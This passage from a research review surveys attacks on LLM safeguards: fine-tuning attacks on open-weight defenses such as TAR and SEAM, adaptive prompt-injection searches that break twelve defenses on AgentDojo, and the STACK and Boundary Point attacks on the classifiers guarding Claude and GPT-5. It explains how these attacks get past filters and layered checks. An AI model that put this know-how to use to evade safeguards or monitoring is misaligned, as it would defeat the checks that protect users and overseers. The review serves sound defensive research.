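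They tried a second attack, Kick-Settle, to support their view that these defenses control only a small region around the released weights. It minimizes $L_h$ alone, starting with several very large steps that move the weights out of that region, then continuing with ordinary training. They report it only for SDD, where it raised the harmful score by 0.639 to 0.709. SDD was a poor choice for this test because the developers' own attack had already raised its score by 0.570 to 0.785. Kick-Settle also lowered the Llama 3.1 version's MMLU score by 11.5 percentage points, so it met the success condition less clearly there.

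### The nine defenses left unattacked

Zloczower and colleagues write that their attack "covers Vaccine, RepNoise, TAR, CTRAP, and SEAM alike", but of these five they tested it only on Vaccine and CTRAP. They classified nine of the 15 defenses based on each defense's training objective, without testing them. These nine include RepNoise and both defenses that simulate several steps of an attack, TAR and the older MLAC.

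TAR would have been an especially useful test because its training already includes a simulated attack similar to Sidestepper, which trains the model first on harmless text and then on hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues added this simulation after such attacks broke an earlier version of TAR, and biology accuracy after these attacks fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent. Mixing the two kinds of text might still work where training on them in sequence fails. Qi and colleagues had already broken TAR by other means, but whether Sidestepper would also break it remains unknown.

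The result for the unlearned model also needs careful interpretation. Fan and colleagues' method had trained it to forget the hazardous biology in WMDP, but Zloczower and colleagues scored it on BeaverTails, which covers harmful requests in general. During the attack, its score rose by 48 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and by 46 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Gains that large suggest that unlearning had badly damaged the model's general abilities and that Sidestepper restored them. A model that could write properly again would give more harmful answers of every kind, so the experiment does not show whether it regained the hazardous biology knowledge.

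Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two of the nine defenses, TAR and SEAM, with attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The more effective attack removes a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues developed it against refusal training, and Łucki and colleagues adapted it to unlearning. Kuo and colleagues applied it by editing the weights directly. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the attack success rate on BeaverTails from 2 to 73 percent with SEAM, compared with 13 to 85 percent for the model without either defense. SEAM's trap depends on the attacker following the gradient of $L_h$, which this attack does not compute.

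TAR held up better, with a rise from 5 to 26 percent. These figures count a request as broken if any of 96 edited versions of the model complied. When Kuo and colleagues used separate prompts to select ten versions in advance, the success rate was 70 percent against SEAM and 15 percent against TAR. They then added direction removal to the training of such defenses, which lowered their attacks' success by 10 to 20 percent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that testing only against fine-tuning is too narrow, because someone running an open model can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

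### Leaving the knowledge out

Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that if a model still has a harmful capability, an attacker can unlock it no matter how the developer has blocked access. The results for TAR and SEAM fit this conjecture. But it is hard to refute, because if a defense withstood attacks indefinitely, supporters of the conjecture could say that the defense must have removed the capability. A better test is to compare a model that has learned the dangerous material with one that never saw it.

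O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. They searched the documents for terms associated with hazardous biology. One version of the filter discarded every document with enough matches, about 8 percent of the main training set. For the final stage of training, another version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered text. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

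They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted far more of this training than models protected with circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing harmless text into the harmful training data, as Sidestepper does, but this did not strengthen the attack. The conjecture predicts this, since harmless training can help an attacker reach knowledge a model already has but cannot supply knowledge it never learned. The comparison is imperfect because they used encyclopedia text instead of instructions and answers, and did not run Sidestepper itself.

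Their results do count against another claim by Zloczower and colleagues, that removing a capability is currently too costly. The three papers cited for that claim all concern changes to already trained models. Filtering avoids those costs, but a developer has to do it before training, so it cannot help with models already released.

Data filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can find and remove documents on a specialist subject such as virology, but propaganda and harassment draw mostly on ordinary language and general knowledge, which a useful model has to learn anyway. BeaverTails requests are closer to propaganda and harassment, so even a model trained on carefully filtered data might do badly on the test that Zloczower and colleagues used.

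Even in biology, an attacker can supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, so the two defenses cover different weaknesses. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They note that someone who can find the right passage needs the model less, although it might still help a novice understand the passage.

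## One search procedure against twelve defenses

Researchers built most of the attacks described so far to break one safeguard, then rebuilt them for others. Nasr and colleagues instead started with a general search procedure and fitted it to twelve published defenses, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injections. They fully or substantially broke all twelve, with success rates above 90 percent for most.

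### The attack loop

In each round of the search, the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores how close each one came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes new ones. Both GCG and a person who keeps rewording a request follow this pattern.

Nasr and colleagues used four forms of the loop. The gradient form was GCG, which they ran against only one defense because they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. In the reinforcement learning form, a language model writes a prompt, receives the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again. Training then adjusts the attacking model's weights so it writes more prompts like the high-scoring ones.

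The evolutionary form doesn't change the attacking model's weights. It keeps a pool of past attempts, and in each round it gives the model some of them with their results and asks for improved versions. The pool preserves prompts of different lengths and styles so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. Each search could query the target up to 800 times. For the human form, the researchers ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

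Scoring is the hardest step to automate. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, the early failures all look alike and the search is little better than guessing. The evolutionary form therefore uses a second language model to read the target's output and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. But an attacker can learn to exploit the score. Against one defense, the reinforcement learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand for this reason.

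### What changed from one defense to the next

The four steps stayed the same for every defense, but the feedback, the objective and the attacker's knowledge varied. Against filters, the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, so it could identify which wording looked less suspicious. Against circuit breakers, the search's score combined the likelihood of a harmful target text with a judge's rating of the reply. One hidden-check defense required a two-part objective, because the attacker had to pass the check and redirect the model at the same time.

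The reinforcement learning attacker also received the methodology section of the paper describing each defense, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

### Results on AgentDojo

The researchers tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent uses email, calendars and similar tools. The agent receives an ordinary task, such as listing the people invited to an event, and encounters injected instructions while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected task. AgentDojo comes with a static attack, a fixed template for the injected text.

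The table gives results in percent for seven of these defenses on two of the models tested. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defense in place.

| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
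| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. But on Gemini, five of these seven defenses did not reliably stop even the static attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defense, so a developer who tested only on that model could have mistaken the model's own resistance for the effect of the defense.

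### Prompting defenses

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are designed for injections that distract the model from the user's task. The search found injections that present the malicious action as a necessary step in that task, so emphasizing the task does not help.

Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeed as little as 1 percent of the time against these defenses, a figure that comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. They also conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. That is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent. They expect a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

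The third prompting defense, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks by adding text to the prompt. Its developers optimized that text against known attacks. Reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO on 98 percent of HarmBench requests, and GCG succeeded on 96 percent.

### Training on known attacks

This group includes circuit breakers and two defenses against prompt injection, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. The reinforcement learning attacker reached a 100 percent success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

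StruQ and MetaSecAlign put untrusted text in a separate part of the model's input and train the model to ignore any instructions there. The attack on StruQ tried to make the model print a fixed phrase and succeeded in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96 percent. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents later devised attack methods that reached 100 percent.

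MetaSecAlign did slow the search down. A successful attack took a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 on a version of Llama 3.3 without this training, but an automated attacker can easily make 37 queries. Many of the successful attacks on this group imitated messages from the system itself. Nasr and colleagues compare the failures to those of image classifiers trained on weak or precomputed attacks.

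### Filters

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text. The first three are small language models trained on examples of harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. On Gemini, the search succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against every detector except PIGuard, where it succeeded 71 percent of the time.

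PIGuard's result came with a drop in the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks, from 74 percent to 39 percent. A filter that blocks this much harmless material will also block some attacks by accident, so PIGuard might lose part of its advantage if its developers tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

Many of the successful injections contained no obvious command. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains that filters learn from a closed set of templates, mostly worded as commands, and so miss the same request when it is phrased as a description. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

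### Hidden checks

The last two defenses rely on a test and assume that the attacker doesn't know about it. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key to repeat, along with the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the defense presumes that the text diverted the model and flags the text. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Reinforcement learning produced text that let the detector repeat the key but still changed the main model's task, for example from judging a message's sentiment to deciding whether it was spam. The main model then did the attacker's task with more than 80 percent accuracy, about as well as with no defense, and Data Sentinel missed the attack every time.

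MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarize the material the agent has retrieved. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the retrieved material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. This works only if an injection has the same effect in both runs.

On Llama 3.3, the search reached a 76 percent success rate against MELON without any information about the design, because it happened to find injections that acted only in the first run. When the researchers gave the attacking model the details of MELON, it quickly found injections designed to act only in the first run, and success rose to 95 percent. Keeping the design secret had therefore given only a little protection. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* supports this result with a different method. AI coding assistants read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON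 and a third defense, DRIFT, and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates by up to 50 to 60 percent.

### Human testers against the search

In the competition, participants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. They beat all 40 challenges, even though the organizers hid the model's name and did not say whether a defense was present.

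Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the automated tests. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them, and the participants together succeeded in all 29. The comparison favors the participants, because each scenario had only one search but up to several hundred people, and a single person's success was enough. The search's results varied a lot from run to run, so several independent runs would probably have narrowed the gap.

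Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was roughly as good as a strong individual, and much of the group's advantage may have come from the number and variety of people trying. An evaluator with a limited budget should probably use both methods, since people found attacks where the search failed.

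### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computing power because they were asking whether each defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. In practice, the AgentDojo attacks needed few queries, with a median of 13 to 110 per successful search, depending on the defense and model. The access they assumed is a bigger concern, because a customer of a hosted service would not normally see a filter's confidence score.

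An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. A service that blocks an account after a few suspicious requests is safer than the last figure suggests, unless the attacker can practice on a private copy of the agent.

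The twelve results can't be ranked against each other because Nasr and colleagues kept each defense's own style of test. The 100 percent against circuit breakers on HarmBench and the 71 percent against PIGuard on AgentDojo measure different things. The researchers also chose the form of attack they expected to work best on each defense, which makes the forms hard to compare.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between GCG, a gradient attack, and TAP, a search guided by language models, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded 24.1 percent of the time and TAP 45.2 percent. Text that GCG had optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. TAP could attack GPT-5 directly and succeeded about 5 percent of the time. These results agree with Nasr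 and colleagues' low opinion of gradient attacks, at least for agents.

### A reply from MetaSecAlign's lead developer

Sizhe Chen, who led the work on MetaSecAlign, has since developed a replacement with several colleagues. One of them, Chawin Sitawarin, built the evolutionary search for Nasr and colleagues. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) accept that adaptive attacks break MetaSecAlign more than 95 percent of the time, and they give two reasons.

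MetaSecAlign was originally trained only on weak, fixed injections. These were replaced with stronger ones by running a version of PAIR during training, with 240 attempts to find the best injection for each example.

The other reason concerns DPO, the training method behind MetaSecAlign, which limits how far the new model can drift from the original. On an input that contains an injection, however, the original model tends to obey it, so DPO holds the new model close to insecure behavior. SecPO changes the ratio of new to original probabilities that DPO uses:

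$$r_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{injected}})}{\pi_0(y\mid x_{\text{injected}})}\qquad r_{\text{SecPO}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{injected}})}{\pi_0(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the new model's probability of reply $y$, and $\pi_0$ gives the original model's. The clean input is the same task with the injection removed. A secure model should respond to the injected input as the original model responds to the clean one, so staying close to that behavior no longer conflicts with security.

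Chen and colleagues ran the evolutionary search on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with the original settings and 800 attempts per scenario. Against Qwen3.6-27B, it succeeded 81.3 percent of the time with no special training, 78.8 percent with MetaSecAlign's training and 8.8 percent with their own training, after which the model still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a separate test of instruction following, training on the stronger injections alone reduced the search's success rate from 93.7 to 60.9 percent, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3 percent.

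These results qualify the comparison with image classifiers. Chen and colleagues generated the injections by attacking a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then reused them as a fixed training set for Qwen. Training on a fixed set of attacks can therefore make a model considerably more robust if the attacks are strong enough and the loss function suits the problem.

The developers ran these tests themselves, and they reused an existing search instead of designing one to attack SecPO. Their defense also requires the agent to know in advance which text is untrusted. The seven AgentDojo attacks that still worked often presented the unauthorized action as part of the user's task, the same approach that had defeated Prompt Sandwiching.

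How well an earlier defense from the same group performed depended heavily on the attack. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model by scoring each token of its reply separately, so that training could discourage only the parts that obey an injection. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 9.0 percent of the time against this model, compared with 94.0 percent against MetaSecAlign. Two months later, Chen and colleagues ran the evolutionary search on SecOPD, and it succeeded 86.7 percent of the time. The search had 800 attempts per example and the trained attacker only ten, which may explain part of the difference.

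### Stronger attackers in late 2026

Developers have also made general-purpose models much harder to attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from a public human red-teaming competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. At Google DeepMind, they built a stronger version of the search to test whether the problem was solved. Sixteen AI agents work in teams, share notes and study each other's best attempts, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

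They tested it on 100 new scenarios in which the injected task is harmless but unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66 percent of scenarios. Three open models, including Kimi K3, resisted in 1 percent.

The strength of the attacking model made a large difference. Within 150 attempts, attackers built on three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, while an attacker built on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios. An evaluator who used only the weaker models would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack.

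These figures do not measure rates of harm, because a model that obeys a harmless injection might still refuse a harmful one. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless tasks to separate a model's ability to ignore injected instructions from its ability to recognize danger, and they note that several harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. They switched off Gemini's external defenses for this test. In a smaller AgentDojo test with those defenses on, their search broke 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. The only adaptive attack they could reproduce from public code broke 2.

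### Defenses by system design

Some newer defenses limit what the agent can do when an injection fools the model. CaMeL plans the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, so an injection in an email can't add a step to the plan. A conventional program then carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defenses because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They point out that these defenses suit only some tasks. If a user asks an agent to read an email and follow the instructions in it, the agent's plan has to depend on the email. They recommend testing such defenses on tasks like this.

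Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of rules. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent works. Their adaptive attack targeted that model by making the malicious action look like an approved part of the task. The standard AgentDojo attack succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time against Progent.

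This is weak evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tried a single handwritten attack on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and suspect the attack's milder wording made the agent less likely to obey it. In one of the three simulated workplaces, no attack succeeded even without a defense, which lowers all three averages. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent.

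Results from other tests vary on how much these designs help. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack from a selection of existing test cases succeeded, even without a defense. On newly generated cases, 17.5 percent of attacks succeeded without a defense, 20 percent with MELON and 2.5 percent with CaMeL, though the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from either Progent or a CaMeL-style control, but this conclusion applies only to its own adaptations of them.

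*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a narrower safeguard, ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can work well when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, but it is harder to write for an agent that may legitimately send emails or move money.

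Attackers can also adapt to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The plan for such an agent must include alternative branches, because nobody knows in advance what the screen will show. An attacker can't add a new action but can use a fake button to steer the agent into a dangerous branch that the plan allows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking the values the agent encounters against the original plan.

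## Attacks on classifiers that guard deployed models

AI companies also use classifiers to stop their customers from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Attackers have found the best of these much harder to break than the small open-source filters tested on AgentDojo.

A jailbreak against a model protected only by refusal training just has to get the model to answer. If the system also has input and output classifiers, the jailbreak must get the request past the first and the answer past the second. Most older jailbreaks, such as GCG, leave the harmful request in plain words. They may stop the model from refusing, but the classifiers can still recognize the request and the answer.

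An attacker can disguise both the request and the reply, but the model then has to understand and write disguised text, which tends to make its answers worse. The attacker also gets little feedback because, like any customer, they see only that the system blocked the request, not the classifier's score.

### Training Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques to them. They also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and have it write new ones. To cover a new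 danger, they can change the rules and generate new data.

The training data therefore contains old attacks in many new forms. But the process generates these forms from descriptions, whereas adversarial training would search for the classifier's weaknesses as it learns.

The output classifier has to judge a reply before it is complete. For a reply of $T$ tokens $t_{1:T}$, with $y=1$ if the whole reply is harmful and $y=0$ otherwise, its training minimizes

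$$\lambda\,L_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, summed over every token. $L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from overfitting the labels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. During training, $p$ gradually shifts from the classifier's score at the current token to its highest score so far in the reply. This matches deployment, where one high score ends the reply.

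### The red-teaming results and the fall from 86 percent

The two best-known results for Constitutional Classifiers come from different systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

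None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. No report answered more than five with the full detail of an unguarded model.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. The result shows that a very strict classifier can withstand many hours of human attack, but it provides little evidence about whether a usable one could.

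The best reports mostly relied on exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others obtained very long answers that earned points through their length. None of the successful attacks used well-known universal jailbreaks that keep the harmful request explicit. One apparently complete break of the system was caused by a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. An evaluator who tested only the classifier would have missed this error.

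Sharma and colleagues later ran a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against a refusal-trained one. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. Most of the prompts failed even against the model with no safety training, and the researchers think this is because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the classifiers.

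The second system used less compute and was less strict, and it covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, and less than 5 percent of the time once the classifiers were added. Refusals of real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more compute. The test shows that the classifiers can handle unfamiliar attacks. Some of the attempts were meant to get past classifiers, but all were static, so the test did not measure how well the classifiers withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

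People did eventually break a version of the system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty program found one universal jailbreak.

### What changed in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could split a harmful request across a long, benign text and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model answer in a code that looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the prompt. Both attacks work because neither classifier checks the prompt and the reply together.

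They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the prompt. This took 50 percent more compute, so they added a lighter classifier in front of it that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage, because each one leads to a check by the exchange classifier instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a harmfulness score from the guarded model's own internal activity. The model has already done most of the work, so the probe costs almost nothing. Training it raises a problem, because each exchange has a single label but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the loss at each token $t$:

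$$\sum_t w_t\,L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over recent tokens, $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Low-scoring tokens hardly count, so the probe can score a harmless opening low even if the exchange later turns dangerous. A high score during a harmless exchange counts heavily, because it would cut off the reply in deployment.

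When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system combines its score with that of a text classifier, with nearly equal weight. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is also much harder to manipulate than its output. The experience with circuit breakers is a reason for caution, since long conversations led models to write harmful text while their internal activity looked harmless. The text classifier offers some protection against this, but only for exchanges the probe has already flagged.

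The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
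| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final version as the most robust, but the counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. At the two-stage system's rate, the final version's 198,000 queries would be expected to reveal between one and two vulnerabilities, and the red teamers found one. There is stronger evidence that the newer systems as a group are more robust than the older one. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. The fall in cost is clearly large.

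Anthropic also advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for their own implementation of the older design, so the new architecture probably accounts for little of that drop.

No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage system that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the program did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty program measures what participants can do in the time they choose to spend, which may be well short of what a determined expert can do.

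### STACK, an attack on one layer at a time

Companies often justify a layered system by comparing it to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning in *STACK* on a system they built from open models. Qwen3-14B answered the requests, while copies of the smaller Gemma 2, prompted with a few labeled examples, screened its inputs and outputs. They let the system refuse 15 percent of harmless requests, which favors the defender but is too many for most products.

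Three older attacks were tried first. The strongest was PAP, which rephrases a request using persuasion techniques. None of the three succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use, even with 40 PAP attempts at each request.

STACK, short for "staged attack", develops a separate jailbreak for each layer and then combines them. The best of four combined attacks succeeded on 71 percent of the same requests, though an attacker would also keep the best one. The searches took 507 hours on a high-end GPU. The classifiers still gave some protection, because the material needed to fool them interfered with the jailbreak of the model itself. Without classifiers, PAP alone did better than STACK.

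The attack depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. Suppose each of three layers lets through one in a hundred of the tricks aimed at it. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked has to find three successful tricks at once, which takes about $100\times100\times100$, or a million, attempts. If the system reveals which layer blocked the request, the attacker can solve one layer, keep that solution and move on to the next, which takes about $100+100+100$, or 300, attempts. Real layers are not independent in this way, but the example shows how much protection a system can lose by revealing which layer blocked a request.

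McKenzie and colleagues found that developers using Claude Opus 4 could see which component had blocked a request, and that an attacker could infer the same about GPT-5 from its behavior over several requests. They report finding vulnerabilities in both by attacking the components separately. They recommend making every refusal look alike and running each request through all the layers even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one did. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker can know the whole design and still not learn what happened at each layer.

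Hiding a system's safeguard layers would not stop someone who develops the attack on another system. McKenzie and colleagues built a stand-in from a different open model with simpler instructions, developed jailbreaks against its classifiers and used them on the original system. The attack succeeded 33 percent of the time, took only 15 GPU-hours and needed 40 attempts per request on the target.

That figure probably overstates how well the attack works somewhat, because the researchers saved time by choosing the best jailbreaks through tests on the target's separate components, which an attacker in this position could not do. They suggest trying combinations on the whole system instead, but that would take more queries. They also expect this version of the attack to fail against classifiers that check a reply as the model writes it, such as Anthropic's, because the classifier would process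 the harmful content before the text meant to fool it. Developers can make transfer harder by training their classifiers on private data and not releasing closely related classifiers.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

STACK needed either a system that revealed details about its defenses or a good substitute to develop the attack on. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), built an automated attack that needs neither. The attack, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, learns only whether the classifier blocked each query. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written attack.

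The idea came from research on images. In 2018 Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published the Boundary Attack, which needs only an image classifier's final label. The attack starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it toward the original picture in small random steps, keeping only the steps after which the classifier is still wrong. The attacker can measure the progress of each step because the distance between two images is easy to calculate.

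If a classifier that guards a chatbot blocks a prompt both before and after a small change, the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. Davies and colleagues still worked close to the line between what the classifier blocks and what it allows, but found a new way to detect small improvements there. This is adapted transfer between two fields, with eight years between the attacks. Davies and colleagues withheld the attack text, the code and some of the method.

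In November 2025, they attacked the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, then tested the resulting jailbreaks on biological misuse questions not used in the search for them. The score is the share of expected technical details in an answer. Both systems scored zero without the attack.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | $330 | $210 |
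| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts | 39.9% | 94.3% |

Simple follow-up prompting raised the scores against Constitutional Classifiers to 68 percent on average and 80.4 percent at best. The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so a typical attempt scored lower than the averages. The two columns also use different sets of questions, so they don't show which company's classifier is stronger.

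These costs are low. Volunteers had spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Constitutional Classifiers and found one universal jailbreak, whereas this search needed a few hundred dollars' worth of queries. But the figures exclude the months that Davies and colleagues spent developing the method. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* adds that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers. Few of them could do this work, but they might not have to, since a skilled attacker can share the text of a universal jailbreak with them.

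The attack was also only partly automatic. It defeated only the classifiers, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak found by people to get past each model's own refusals. They consider this the easier part because people routinely defeat refusal training.

More importantly, the accounts used in the experiment were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who triggered so many blocks would probably have lost access long before the search finished. The experiment therefore shows that the classifiers can be broken, but not that an outsider could have broken the whole service the same way.

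The Anthropic system they attacked predates Cunningham and colleagues' final design, which began a trial on real traffic on December 1, 2025. Anthropic's early tests suggest that probes of the model's internal activity may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text.

### Monitoring patterns across queries

Davies and colleagues doubt that better classifiers alone can solve the problem, because their method is a general way of improving attacks and does not depend on one flaw. They recommend monitoring many queries together, because the hundreds of thousands of related blocked queries from a search should stand out even though any one of them may look unremarkable.

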